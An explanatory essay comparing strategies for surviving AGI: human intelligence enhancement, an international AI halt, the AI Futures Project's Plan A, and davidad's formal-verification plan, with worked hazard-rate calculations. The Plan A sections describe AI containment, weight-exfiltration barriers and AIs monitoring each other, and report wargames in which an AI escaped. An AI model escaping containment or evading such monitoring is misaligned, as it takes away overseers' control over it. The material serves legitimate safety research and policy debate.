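Gene editing, brain–computer interfaces, drugs or cell transplants could in principle raise adults' intelligence, but none of these has yet made a healthy person much smarter.

Gene editing would change intelligence-related variants in living brain cells. In a simpler case in early 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, by correcting one well-understood gene in his liver. Raising intelligence would require many different edits in a large share of the brain's neurons, which are much harder to reach than liver cells. Brain–computer interfaces would connect neurons to electronics through implanted electrodes. Elon Musk's company Neuralink has used them to let paralysed people control computers, which restores a lost ability but doesn't improve reasoning. Drugs would be the easiest method to distribute, if someone found one with a large effect. Transplants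 would add new neurons grown from stem cells, but a commenter on Benson-Tilsen's survey of the field, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, warned that wrongly connected neurons are a bigger problem than missing ones.

Some people prefer enhancing adults purely because of time. LessWrong's *Intelligence Amplification* page lists an essay on editing adults' genes by two pseudonymous writers, GeneSmith and kman. GeneSmith later explained that the reason for writing it, at the end of 2023, was a belief that there would probably not be enough time to enhance embryos instead. A commenter on the *FAQ* recalled an interview in which Yudkowsky gave the same reason for favouring gene therapy in adult volunteers. But GeneSmith and kman later wrote *How to Make Superbabies*, and GeneSmith planned to work on both routes because both need a way to make many edits at once.

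Benson-Tilsen agrees with the logic. If he thought anyone could greatly enhance adults in less than a couple of decades, he would work on that, and he would probably join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed. He doubts that adult methods would be faster without such a project, mainly because of how researchers would have to learn what works.

For embryos, researchers can learn the effects of genetic variants by studying the billions of people who already carry different combinations of them. For adults, a team would have to treat a volunteer, wait perhaps a year and then measure the change, which gives a single data point. That result would be hard to interpret because the volunteer might score better simply from practice, or might need years to develop new ways of thinking after a treatment that did work. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe,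 but nobody has a good way to measure the relevant kind of intelligence in animals.

The adult brain is also harder to change. It has already pruned many of its connections and stabilised others, and has lost the developmental processes that help a growing brain compensate for a disturbance. The skull, the immune system and the blood-brain barrier all hinder delivery. Benson-Tilsen thinks each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could take several years, and that large gains could require several such increases. He also sees no large market to pay for parallel experiments, whereas parents who want healthy children create steady demand for reprogenetics. He concludes that adult methods would need a long series of slow experiments, probably lasting decades.

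That estimate is a judgement, and he says he could easily be wrong. He repeatedly labels the numbers in the survey's opening summary table as made up. Another commenter on the *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* thought he underrated brain–computer interfaces. Readers of the *FAQ* also pointed out that adults can consent to treatment and that adult trials give results sooner than raising children does.

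The choice between enhancing embryos and enhancing adults depends on how many years the adult route would save and how much less likely it is to work. If AGI has a constant chance h of arriving each year, being ready k years sooner multiplies the chance of finishing before AGI by 1/(1 − h)^k.

| Yearly hazard | Ready 5 years sooner | Ready 15 years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 times the chance | 2.2 times the chance |
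| 10% | 1.7 times | 4.9 times |
| 20% | 3.1 times | 28 times |

Suppose, for illustration, that the embryo route is five times as likely to work as the adult one. If the adult route saves 15 years, it is far better at a hazard of 20%, about level at 10% and worse at 5%, so the choice depends on the forecast. If it saves only five years, the embryo route is better at all three hazards. Benson-Tilsen's view is close to the second case. His disagreement with supporters of adult enhancement is therefore mostly about biology, and a new AGI forecast would not necessarily change his choice.

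In his comparison, he also assumes that the embryo route needs no full trial, because natural variation has already supplied the data. The doubt about adding up effects matters most here, because if very large gains go wrong in unexpected ways, developers might have to raise one group of children, learn from the results and try again. A second round would add about 20 years, which cuts the chance of finishing before AGI by 64% at an annual hazard of 5% and by 88% at 10%.

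### What a ten-year head start is worth

Benson-Tilsen concedes at the start of the *FAQ* that reprogenetics is almost totally useless if AGI comes within 15 years. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can think through new problems as people do and improve itself, and that would probably take over the world soon after its creation. This is a higher bar than being able to do most jobs, so someone could expect AI that does most jobs in 2032 and still expect AGI in his sense much later.

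He then asks what it would be worth to speed the work up. Suppose enhanced people would make the world safe in 50 years, and extra effort now brings that forward to 40. The effort makes a difference only if AGI would have arrived between those two dates. At a constant hazard h, the reduction in risk is

(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

Benson-Tilsen works out the results for 5% and 10%. The other rows apply the same formula.

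| Yearly hazard | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 point |
| Either 20% or 2%, equally likely | 22.3% | 18.2% | 4.1 points |

At a 20% hazard, the bet is almost worthless. The last row describes a person who thinks the true hazard is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. This person's median date for AGI is only about eight years away, yet the head start is still worth about 4 percentage points, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the hazard is 2%. Averaging the two hazards first, to get 11%, would give only 0.7 points.

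Slow bets therefore keep some value when the hazard is uncertain, but only in proportion to the probability a person gives the low figure. Someone who gives the 2% hazard a probability of one in ten gets 0.8 points, while someone who rules it out gets almost nothing. For this reason, the *FAQ* includes a section arguing that nobody should be more than 80% sure of AGI within 15 years, a question Benson-Tilsen has also debated with the alignment researcher Abram Demski.

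Benson-Tilsen's own forecast is much less alarming than the ones in his examples. Mother Jones reports that he puts the odds of AGI turning against humanity at around 20% by 2050. That implies a yearly hazard of about 0.9%, which makes the ten-year head start worth about 6 percentage points. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 mostly expected AGI much sooner, though their answers were about a system that can automate most jobs. Assuming a constant hazard, the head start is worth about 3 points if the median is ten years away and 0.3 if it is five. Benson-Tilsen and a typical respondent could therefore value the same project very differently even if they disagreed only about the date.

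All these figures assume that the rescue works, that AGI is certain to be disastrous without it, and that money and effort can bring the date forward by ten years. For example, if enhanced people had a 20% chance of succeeding, and AGI had an 80% chance of being disastrous if they didn't, the gain would fall from 5.2 points to 0.8 at a 5% hazard, and from 1.0 to 0.15 at 10%. These would still be large effects for a small field. But the unadjusted figures are not comparable with djbinder's tiny estimate for emulation, which discounts for failure and assumes that $100 million saves about nine days rather than ten years.

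A more detailed model appears in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (tsvibt, 2022). Once a method of amplification exists, nobody has any chance of solving alignment for 20 years, which roughly matches the time children need to grow up. The enhanced people then work through ten stages of research, one after another, each taking two years on average. So the whole plan takes about 40 years from the day the method is ready. Benson-Tilsen asks how much it helps to have the method ready in s₁ years instead of s₂. With a constant hazard, his integral reduces to

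[(1 − h)^s₁ − (1 − h)^s₂] × S

where S is the chance that the plan would finish before AGI if the method were ready today. At a hazard of 5%, S is about 13.5%. The chance that AGI stays away for five years is 77.4%, and for ten years 59.9%. Having the method ready in five years instead of ten is therefore worth 17.5% of 13.5%, or a little over 2.3 percentage points.

| Method ready in | Instead of | Yearly hazard | Reduction in risk |
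|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 5% | 2.3 points |
| 5 years | 15 years | 5% | 4.2 points |
| 10 years | 15 years | 5% | 1.8 points |
| 10 years | 20 years | 5% | 3.2 points |
| 10 years | 15 years | 3% | 3.1 points |

The same five years are worth less if they come later, because AGI is more likely to have arrived already. With a hazard of 10%, the formula's result for the first row falls to 0.4 points, and with 20% it falls to less than 0.01. Under short timelines, enhancement looks no better in this model than in the simple one. Both models also share a weak point, which is that they give the enhanced group a very high chance of solving alignment within about 50 years. tsvibt calls this arguably optimistic but not crazy. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen describes some of the model's background assumptions as "rather questionable", including the assumption that the project has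 no effect on when AGI arrives. Enhanced people might speed AGI up, or the prospect of them might slow it down by offering another way to the scientific progress that AI companies promise. He expects this slowing effect to be small.

Someone who is confident that AGI is close might still prefer to spend the money on work in the few years before it arrives. Benson-Tilsen replies, as pessimists often do, that very little would work in so short a time anyway. His first priority is to halt AGI development, and he sees enhancement as a way to use the extra time. RobertM, a commenter who probably expects AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen does, thought this part of the argument should persuade even people who are fairly confident that timelines are short, unless they believe something useful can be done in the short term.

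### Why the field has little money

Benson-Tilsen says several funders, whom he doesn't name, have told him they don't want to support reprogenetics because they think AGI is coming too soon for it to matter. He suggests that their position, if coherent, must mean something like a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years, and he argues that someone who puts the chance at 40% should decide differently. At 40%, the chance of no AGI within 20 years is 60%, six times as high as it is at 90%.

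A commenter on the *FAQ* disputed that forecasts affect whether the research happens. The commenter argued that the obstacles are law and stigma, which long predate worries about AI timelines and have also prevented the cloning of exceptionally intelligent people. Benson-Tilsen replied that tens of people had told him short timelines were a main reason, or the main reason, they thought reprogenetics wouldn't help. He puts public support for using the technology at roughly 30% for raising intelligence and 45% for preventing disease.

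Stigma and law probably explain why governments and universities stay away from genetic intelligence enhancement, since few of them base decisions on when AGI will arrive. Forecasts matter more among the small number of donors who already worry about AI, who are also the people most likely to fund enhancement as a safety measure. If many of them have ruled it out because they expect AGI to arrive too soon, those who remain would be funding an unusually neglected field. Benson-Tilsen makes this neglect part of his pitch, asking whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up human intelligence amplification.

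## Halting AI first and using the time to enhance people

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that AI could kill everyone in 2028, in 2032 or whenever the next breakthrough comes, yet the project they find most promising, enhancing people, would take decades. They can hold both views because their plan starts with a treaty that stops everyone from developing more capable AI. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents enhancement as one of several ways to use the time this would provide. Yudkowsky and Soares have talked to biotech researchers who see promising approaches, but they are very uncertain whether enhancement would work in practice. They are more confident that it deserves far more investment than it gets.

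They also say that enhancement can't run alongside AI development. Even if today's AI helped produce people well beyond Einstein's level, those people probably couldn't design an aligned superintelligence during an arms race. The plan needs many enhanced researchers with years or decades to work.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a convincing idea from one that worked. Scientists usually discover such mistakes when an experiment fails, but a failed superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. Researchers enhanced to a step or two beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and expect a plan to work only when it would. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an enhanced group might try to seize power, but they think good institutions could manage that risk if the group's members were visibly altruistic from the start and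 their intelligence rose slowly.

Yudkowsky's earlier essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. But he and Soares don't expect a ban to last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page of the book's online material, they write that researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI eventually, or that someone would evade the ban. They think the important questions are how much time people can gain and what to do with it.

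### How a halt changes the calculation

Suppose AGI would arrive in T years without a halt, and a halt delays it by D years. A bet with lead time L is then ready in time if

T + D > L

Someone who expects AGI in five years can therefore back a 25-year project without contradiction if they expect a halt to add more than 20 years. In this formula, an extra year of halt counts the same as an extra year before AGI.

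Nobody can count on a halt, so the calculation also needs the probability of getting one. Take two of the invented bets from the first section. A needs three years and has a 2% chance of working if it is ready in time. C needs 25 years and has a 20% chance. Set the yearly hazard at 20%, and suppose that a halt begins immediately with probability q. The hazard is zero while the halt lasts and returns to its old level, h, when it ends. If the halt lasts D years, and D is no longer than L, the value of a bet is

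p × [q × (1 − h)^(L − D) + (1 − q) × (1 − h)^L]

For C, with a 10% chance of a 20-year halt, the first term in the brackets is 0.1 × 0.8^5, or 3.3%, and the second is 0.9 × 0.8^25, or 0.3%. C therefore has a 3.6% chance of being ready in time, which makes it worth 0.7%.

| Chance of a halt | How long it lasts | Value of A | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.0% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.1% | 0.1% |
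| 10% | 20 years | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 25 years | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 6.3% risk of collapse each year | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 6.3% risk of collapse each year | 1.3% | 1.8% |

Even with the AGI forecast unchanged, a one-in-ten chance of a 25-year halt makes C nearly twice as valuable as A, but the same chance of a ten-year halt barely helps C.

The collapse risk in the last two rows comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that has proposed a US–China deal to slow AI down. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project estimates a roughly 48% chance of its deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. This is equivalent to a constant risk of 6.3% a year. At that rate, a halt has about a one-in-five chance of lasting 25 years. If enhanced people needed another 15 years to solve alignment, the halt would have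 to last 40 years, which has a 7% chance.

The AGI forecast still matters because the halt has to start before AGI arrives. If governments need three years to negotiate, the probability that AGI arrives first is 49% if its annual chance of arriving is 20%, and 14% if that chance is 5%. A halt could also delay a bet's results by removing AI that would have sped up the research, though Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI built specifically for biotechnology might still help.

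### Yudkowsky's objection to comparing timelines

Yudkowsky has little patience for people who trade predictions of when AGI will arrive. In a LessWrong discussion of an older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which many readers associated with dates around 2050, he wrote that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. He had told Cotra that her timelines were too long, but only because he felt obliged to say in which direction she was wrong.

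A commenter replied that people can also be wrong by expecting AGI too soon, and that Cotra would deserve credit if the short forecasts failed. The commenter also thought that Yudkowsky's bet about 2030 and his tweet about children not living to see kindergarten implied a median forecast of 2028 to 2030 for AI capable of destroying humanity.

Yudkowsky answered by criticising the title of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario. He thought the title would damage its authors' credibility once 2027 came, and said he had long been telling people to stop "trading their stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs". A member of the project replied that the team would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had complained. Another participant argued that people who believe AGI is near should say so loudly, so that others treat the problem as urgent and can correct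 them if the date passes.

That reply is a good defence of publishing forecasts, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky needs a forecast of when AGI will arrive to choose his bet. He wants a halt whether AGI is three years away or fifteen. His plan does require a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

### Plan A, which would pause later and use AI labour

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a different way of buying time. Its scenario is called Plan A because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. The United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives ten years later than it otherwise would, in 2040 according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

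The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, has short timelines. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he gave the end of 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research. He wants the two countries to ban the very fast progress that could follow. Under his plan, they would also make AI companies publish their research, let other companies and countries catch up, and build new data centres so that a rival could destroy them if the deal fails.

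Under Plan A, AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s and then pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the next stage in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Operators would keep the AIs in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies would watch everything they did, and people would keep testing the defences. Researchers would first get enough useful work from these AIs to make them more trustworthy, then put billions of them to work on alignment. If alignment were still unsolved by 2040, the pause could continue.

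A ten-year delay is far too short for a 25-year project. Plan A instead relies on AI to shorten the lead time. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't solve alignment. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" (short for minimum viable product) for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He writes that building one plausibly requires some success at giving AI human-like values, whereas enhanced people might have those values by default and still be better at alignment research than anyone alive today. Plan A therefore needs part of the solution to alignment before developers can trust the AI workforce,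 and it relies on containment until then. Enhancement avoids this problem but takes decades to produce its workforce.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that containment is enough. They argue that an AI that can solve a problem the best human researchers can't must be capable enough to be dangerous, and that people couldn't check whether its proposals were safe. Kokotajlo thinks AI at the level of top experts is still weak enough to control and probably strong enough to do the work, though he isn't sure. He thinks that even if Plan A happens, there is about a 15% chance it ends in total catastrophe.

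Carlsmith also argues that supporters of enhancement who think even an alignment MVP couldn't solve alignment need to explain why enhanced people could. They can answer that enhanced people would have better judgement and more trustworthy motives. That is a good answer if the main problem is that people can't trust what AI tells them, but a weaker one if alignment is too hard for any mind close to the human range.

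Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky both fear that superintelligence is only a few years away, so a difference in dates can't explain why Kokotajlo would pause in the mid-2030s and Yudkowsky would stop now. They disagree about whether people can get safe and useful alignment work from AI as capable as top experts.

### Whether people would waste the time

Halting AI achieves little unless people use the extra time. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, one reader argued that people would use the extra years for enhancement. A team member replied that enhancement is only one of several ways the world could become better prepared. Others include better public reasoning and reliable lie detectors. Enhanced people might also speed up the race to superintelligence.

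The team member added that raising the whole population's IQ by three standard deviations, or 45 points, would take at least 40 years even if everything went extremely quickly. That estimate applies to the reader's proposal to enhance most people. Yudkowsky and Soares need only a large group of enhanced researchers, who could be ready sooner. The reader thought the underlying disagreement was about how hard alignment is, and suggested that people today might be further from solving it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon.

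Another reader thought a long halt would be useful even without enhancement. The great powers might become as friendly over a century as France and Germany have since 1926, and could then restart AI development more safely. Alexander thinks the delay should be decades rather than centuries, because the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic builds up while people wait. He expects AI to help reduce those risks.

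### Whether a halt would last

Kokotajlo's main objection to an immediate shutdown, which he calls Plan S, is that it probably wouldn't last, and companies would then go back to racing at full speed. He also worries that a secret project might eventually overtake everyone during a total halt, whereas under Plan A the open projects keep moving and can stay ahead of it.

Alexander gives figures for some of these risks. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing AI chips and estimates that a government hiding the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Chips and algorithms would also improve until a much smaller facility could train a dangerous model. Alexander also cites past nuclear agreements as warnings. The Iran deal barely lasted two years, and the START and New START agreements lasted for decades before expiring in 2026. However,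 the START agreements lasted about as long as a 25-year bet would need.

Friedman's criticism is about incentives. Inspectors can find out whether a country is cheating, but they can't make its government want to stay in the agreement as technology and leaders change. He argues that Washington would object to Plan A because it gives China access to American research and time to catch up. A total halt would avoid that but preserve America's lead, so Friedman expects Beijing to see it as containment. One advantage of a halt is its simple basic rule. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A describes in detail how each side would monitor and threaten the other's computers but has no procedures for making decisions.

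Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* that leaders who expect AI to kill them and their children will keep a treaty and help enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares still want real monitoring, since some countries might not believe the danger. Monitoring looks feasible for now. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, also from the book's website, explains that as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips, the large data centres required are hard to hide because of the power lines they need. Better algorithms would reduce that number, so Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban the research that produces them. How long a halt could last therefore depends partly on how fast algorithms improve despite the ban, so estimating it requires a forecast of AI progress.

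A reader of *AI 2040* suggested making a collapse less dangerous by destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The reader estimated that rebuilding them and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to restore the treaty. Adding a ten-year rebuilding period to the worked example raises C's chance of being ready under the fragile halt from 28% to 53%.

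A member of the AI Futures Project said this proposal was plausibly at least as good as Plan A, but worried that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would be a much bigger advantage if no new chips were being made. The reader replied that most chips fail after about five years, and that governments serious enough to destroy their own chip factories would probably find a secret project and bomb it.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to something like a shutdown if it proved more feasible and more stable than Plan A. The stability of a treaty therefore comes close to deciding which option he backs.

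### Where coordination stands in late 2026

Neither plan is close to happening. The main recent U.S. agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. None of these limits how capable a model may become.

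The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it isn't legally enforceable and that he still supports rapid AI development. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies' outside auditors might give governments more information about the models, but a halt would also need limits on development and agreement from China.

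The think tank IFP recommends using the existing dialogue on AI between the United States and China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow both countries because Chinese developers build heavily on American progress.

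Estimates of the chance of a deal are low. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, according to 80,000 Hours, while Friedman reports a range of 3–15% among the individual authors. An older forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), put the chance at 17% by 2030 and 36% by 2040. A treaty that only monitored AI development would count, so the chance of a halt should be lower.

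A crisis could change these odds quickly. Kokotajlo says people in Washington know what is politically possible now but can't predict what will be possible after AI transforms things. His team has run about 100 exercises role-playing the arrival of advanced AI. In roughly four, an AI escaped and the players responded with an international shutdown, though the United States, China or both kept a small secret project going. Because these are games, the frequency is weak evidence about real governments, but the exercises suggest that a halt might come only after AI is dangerous, and that countries might start cheating at once.

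In the worked example, the chance of a fragile halt must reach about 20% before C overtakes A, which is higher than most of these estimates. But for a pessimist who thinks A has almost no chance of working, C may already be the best option, and even a 5% chance of a fragile halt makes C nearly five times as valuable.

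## AI-assisted formal verification, which needs capable AI before uncontrollable AI

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could check whether a powerful AI's proposals are safe. Formal verification is a partial answer, because a computer can check a mathematical proof even if no one trusts the AI that wrote it. Checking a proof is quick even when finding it takes enormous effort. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a program of only 300 lines that can check any proof in standard mathematics.

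Dalrymple (davidad), who presented the uploading plan, also has an alignment plan built on this idea. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) describes an AI system powerful enough to end the period in which somebody might create a catastrophic AI. The proof would show only that the system's actions are unlikely to cause certain kinds of harm, not that the system shares human values. This would protect people while they work on a more complete solution.

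### How the plan would work

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) gives a longer explanation, which davidad proofread. In the first step, language models close to AGI turn existing scientific knowledge into a formal world model, a mathematical description of what would happen if an AI took a given action. The model covers many scales, from quantum chemistry up to everyday objects, but uses the finer scales only where they matter. For example, it needs the laws of chemistry for a robot running a chemistry experiment, but usually not for one in an ordinary room. Human experts review the model line by line.

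Nobody could be sure that a single model was right, so the plan uses a large set of models and requires the proof to hold for all of them. It relies on infra-Bayesianism, which extends probability theory to cases where nobody can justify a particular probability. Similarly, an investor who can't say how likely a market crash is can still require a plan that survives one.

Other AI systems help people write the safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Some look for situations that meet the specification but that people would hate, so that the people writing it can close the gaps. Because different groups will want different things, the plan includes a bargaining procedure to choose between them.

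Developers then train a policy, the part of an AI that chooses its actions, inside the world model. A program called a model checker tries to prove an upper limit on the chance that the policy will violate the specification. AI suggests where the checker should look, but the design ensures that a bad or dishonest suggestion can only slow the search and can't make a false proof pass.

Finally, people run ordinary safety tests on the policy and deploy it for a limited time. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week for the main policy and a minute for the agents it trains for narrow tasks. An agent loses reward if it runs past its deadline, which gives it a reason to stop.

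In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) turned the idea into a programme for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has since redirected it. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within agreed limits, starting with a single task such as balancing an electricity grid. If the gatekeeper couldn't verify the AI's main policy, a more cautious backup would take over. The system would also compare incoming observations with the world model and report any mismatch.

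### What a proof would and would not cover

Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the chance that an AI injures somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Applied to one hour's work by a robot arm in a warehouse, it might require that

P(injured if the arm works, and unharmed if it stays still) ≤ 1/1,000,000

The rest of this example is invented. The world model assumes that people move at no more than 2 metres per second, that the sensor is wrong by at most 10 centimetres and that the brake stops the arm within half a second. It also assumes that the sensor and the brake each have at most a one-in-two-million chance of failing during the hour. Nobody is near the arm at the start. The controller stops the arm permanently as soon as the sensor shows a person within 1.2 metres of the area the arm can reach.

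That person is really at least 1.1 metres away, and can cover only 1 metre before the arm stops. The arm can therefore hit someone only if the sensor or the brake fails, and the chance of that is at most

1/2,000,000 + 1/2,000,000 = 1/1,000,000

This argument covers every path that a person could take through the warehouse, which no number of trial runs could do. It doesn't cover someone who runs at 3 metres per second, a box that slips from the arm and hits a person beyond the arm's reach, or an injury that happens after the hour ends. The failure rates are measured, and if they are wrong, the limit is wrong too, even though every line of the proof is correct. Modellers could add running people and falling boxes to the world model, but only if they thought of those cases.

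Errors in the world model also matter more the longer a system runs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε at 0.1% a day, this guarantees 99.3% for a week, 69% for a year and less than 3% for ten years. That is a good reason to keep deployments short. But davidad's original post allowed the main policy to run for decades if its founders thought fully solving alignment would take that long. To guarantee 99% over 20 years, ε would have to be about one in 730,000 a day.

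### Three hypotheses

The plan depends on three main hypotheses. davidad's *scientific sufficiency* hypothesis is that people can build a world model that is accurate enough for the plan and that they understand as well as existing science. The model would not need to settle every open question in physics, since the checker could reject any policy that might interfere with physics experiments. But it might need to include much of the biosphere and human society, and no computer can simulate even a whole room molecule by molecule. davidad thought the work would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which a later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explanation found very implausible. Experts reviewing the model would also need to understand its mathematics, and Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, said only three people in the world fully understood her writing on it.

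The *deontic sufficiency* hypothesis is that a fairly simple set of limits would make human survival likely, without a full account of what people value. davidad compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which you can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. He hopes to express many of the limits as boundaries the AI may not cross, such as a person's body. Such limits could protect people from violence and pandemics, but they would probably prevent the AI from curing cancer, which happens inside the body. Aiming only to make survival likely makes the specification easier to write, but Kolly and Segerie think relying on that specification for decades could be risky while a very influential AI is running.

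The *model-checking feasibility* hypothesis is that a checker can prove useful limits on the behaviour of a capable policy. In 2017 the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons, and by 2022 they could handle a million. Kolly and Segerie were unsure whether checking would scale from simple environments, such as Atari games, to anything like the real world within a few years. In davidad's wording, checking must also become feasible soon enough for a sufficiently large group of developers to benefit from switching to it.

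davidad expected any failure of these hypotheses to show up before deployment, so that the project would flop without causing a catastrophe. That is easiest to accept for model checking, because a checker that can't find a proof produces no proof. A world model that leaves out something important could still pass every check.

### Two related proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro focus on the hardware that a dangerous AI would need to use. They want chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets agreed rules, and DNA synthesisers and drones that block unsafe instructions in the same way. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, so the guarantee would apply to hostile AIs as well as friendly ones, and to careless or malicious users.

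They also expect the most powerful verified programs to be ordinary code, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the useful algorithms, and AI would then translate them into code. An AI could do this by writing out its own knowledge. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this may take AGI, since humans are the only species that can do it fairly well. Some researchers think AGI would already be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's network from outside. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy example in which an automated method turned a network that had learned to add into Python code. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers the network never saw in training.

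*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and 14 others, treats all these ideas as one family. Each combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, and the authors rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, with no guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. The authors consider only levels 8 to 10 strong, and most current safety testing falls well below that. Their example applications range from translating software into another programming language to stabilising the climate.

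Partial success would be useful, according to the paper, and software translation needs no model of human society. Someone could support verification for such purposes under almost any forecast of AI timelines. But a pessimist who hopes it will prevent a catastrophe needs something much closer to davidad's original plan.

### Why the window matters more than the date

In the comments on his 2022 post, davidad called the plan a compromise "motivated by short timelines" and by slow progress on the theory of alignment. He would have preferred AI that people could trust as a moral agent, but feared that somebody would build AGI before anyone knew how to make it trustworthy. The plan also relies on a forecast of how long AI will be useful enough to do the work before it becomes uncontrollable.

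Kolly and Segerie wrote that the plan was impossible in 2023 and that developers would have to be very close to AGI to complete it. The major AI companies would also have to stop building larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing. Their biggest technical doubt was that writing the world model might take more ability than publishing papers at a leading AI conference, and they expected AI to start improving itself once it could publish such papers. If they are right, AI capable enough to help will arrive only after the dangerous period has begun, and there will be no time to carry out the plan without global coordination.

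Let U be the year in which AI becomes useful enough for the whole project, C the year in which AI that nobody can control arrives, and D the number of years the project takes. It can finish in time if

C − U ≥ D

A pause of P years during the window adds P to the left-hand side. The table uses invented dates and a three-year project.

| AI useful enough | Uncontrollable AI | Pause | Window | Does a three-year project fit? |
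|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2032 | None | 6 years | Yes |
| 2030 | 2032 | None | 2 years | No |
| 2045 | 2046 | None | 1 year | No |
| 2045 | 2046 | 2 years | 3 years | Just |

A person who expects uncontrollable AI in 2032 can therefore have more reason to back this bet than one who expects it in 2046. Longer timelines instead favor brain emulation and genetic enhancement, because each extra year before AGI improves their chances.

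The same point holds when the dates are uncertain. Suppose that once useful AI exists, uncontrollable AI has a constant chance k of arriving each year. A project that takes D years then finishes in time with probability (1 − k)^D, regardless of when useful AI arrives. For a three-year project, this is 86% if k is 5%, 51% if k is 20% and 12.5% if k is 50%.

The date still matters somewhat, because people can prepare. They can design the modelling language, train reviewers and negotiate a pause before AI is ready to do the main work. Suppose the project would take four years if it started in 2026, and each decade of preparation halves that time. By 2045 it would take about 13 months, which is a month too long for a one-year window. Whether a late date makes up for a short window depends on how much of the work people can do without advanced AI.

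Dalrymple's 2024 thesis includes a further forecast, about how long rival developers would have to restrict themselves to verified systems. They would give up some profit during those years, so a long wait makes them less willing to cooperate. In his model, the share of AI's economic value that they keep is equivalent to

γ^T + a × (1 − γ^T)

T is the number of years of restriction, a is the fraction of unrestricted AI's profits that verified systems earn in the meantime, and γ is 1/1.0533, which discounts later profits by about 5% a year. The first two rows use the thesis's estimates of what people believed then and would believe after a successful programme. The third uses its estimate of the actual situation after a successful programme.

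| Situation | T | a | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 23% |
| Belief after success | 13 years | 6% | 54% |
| Reality after success | 10 years | 17% | 66% |

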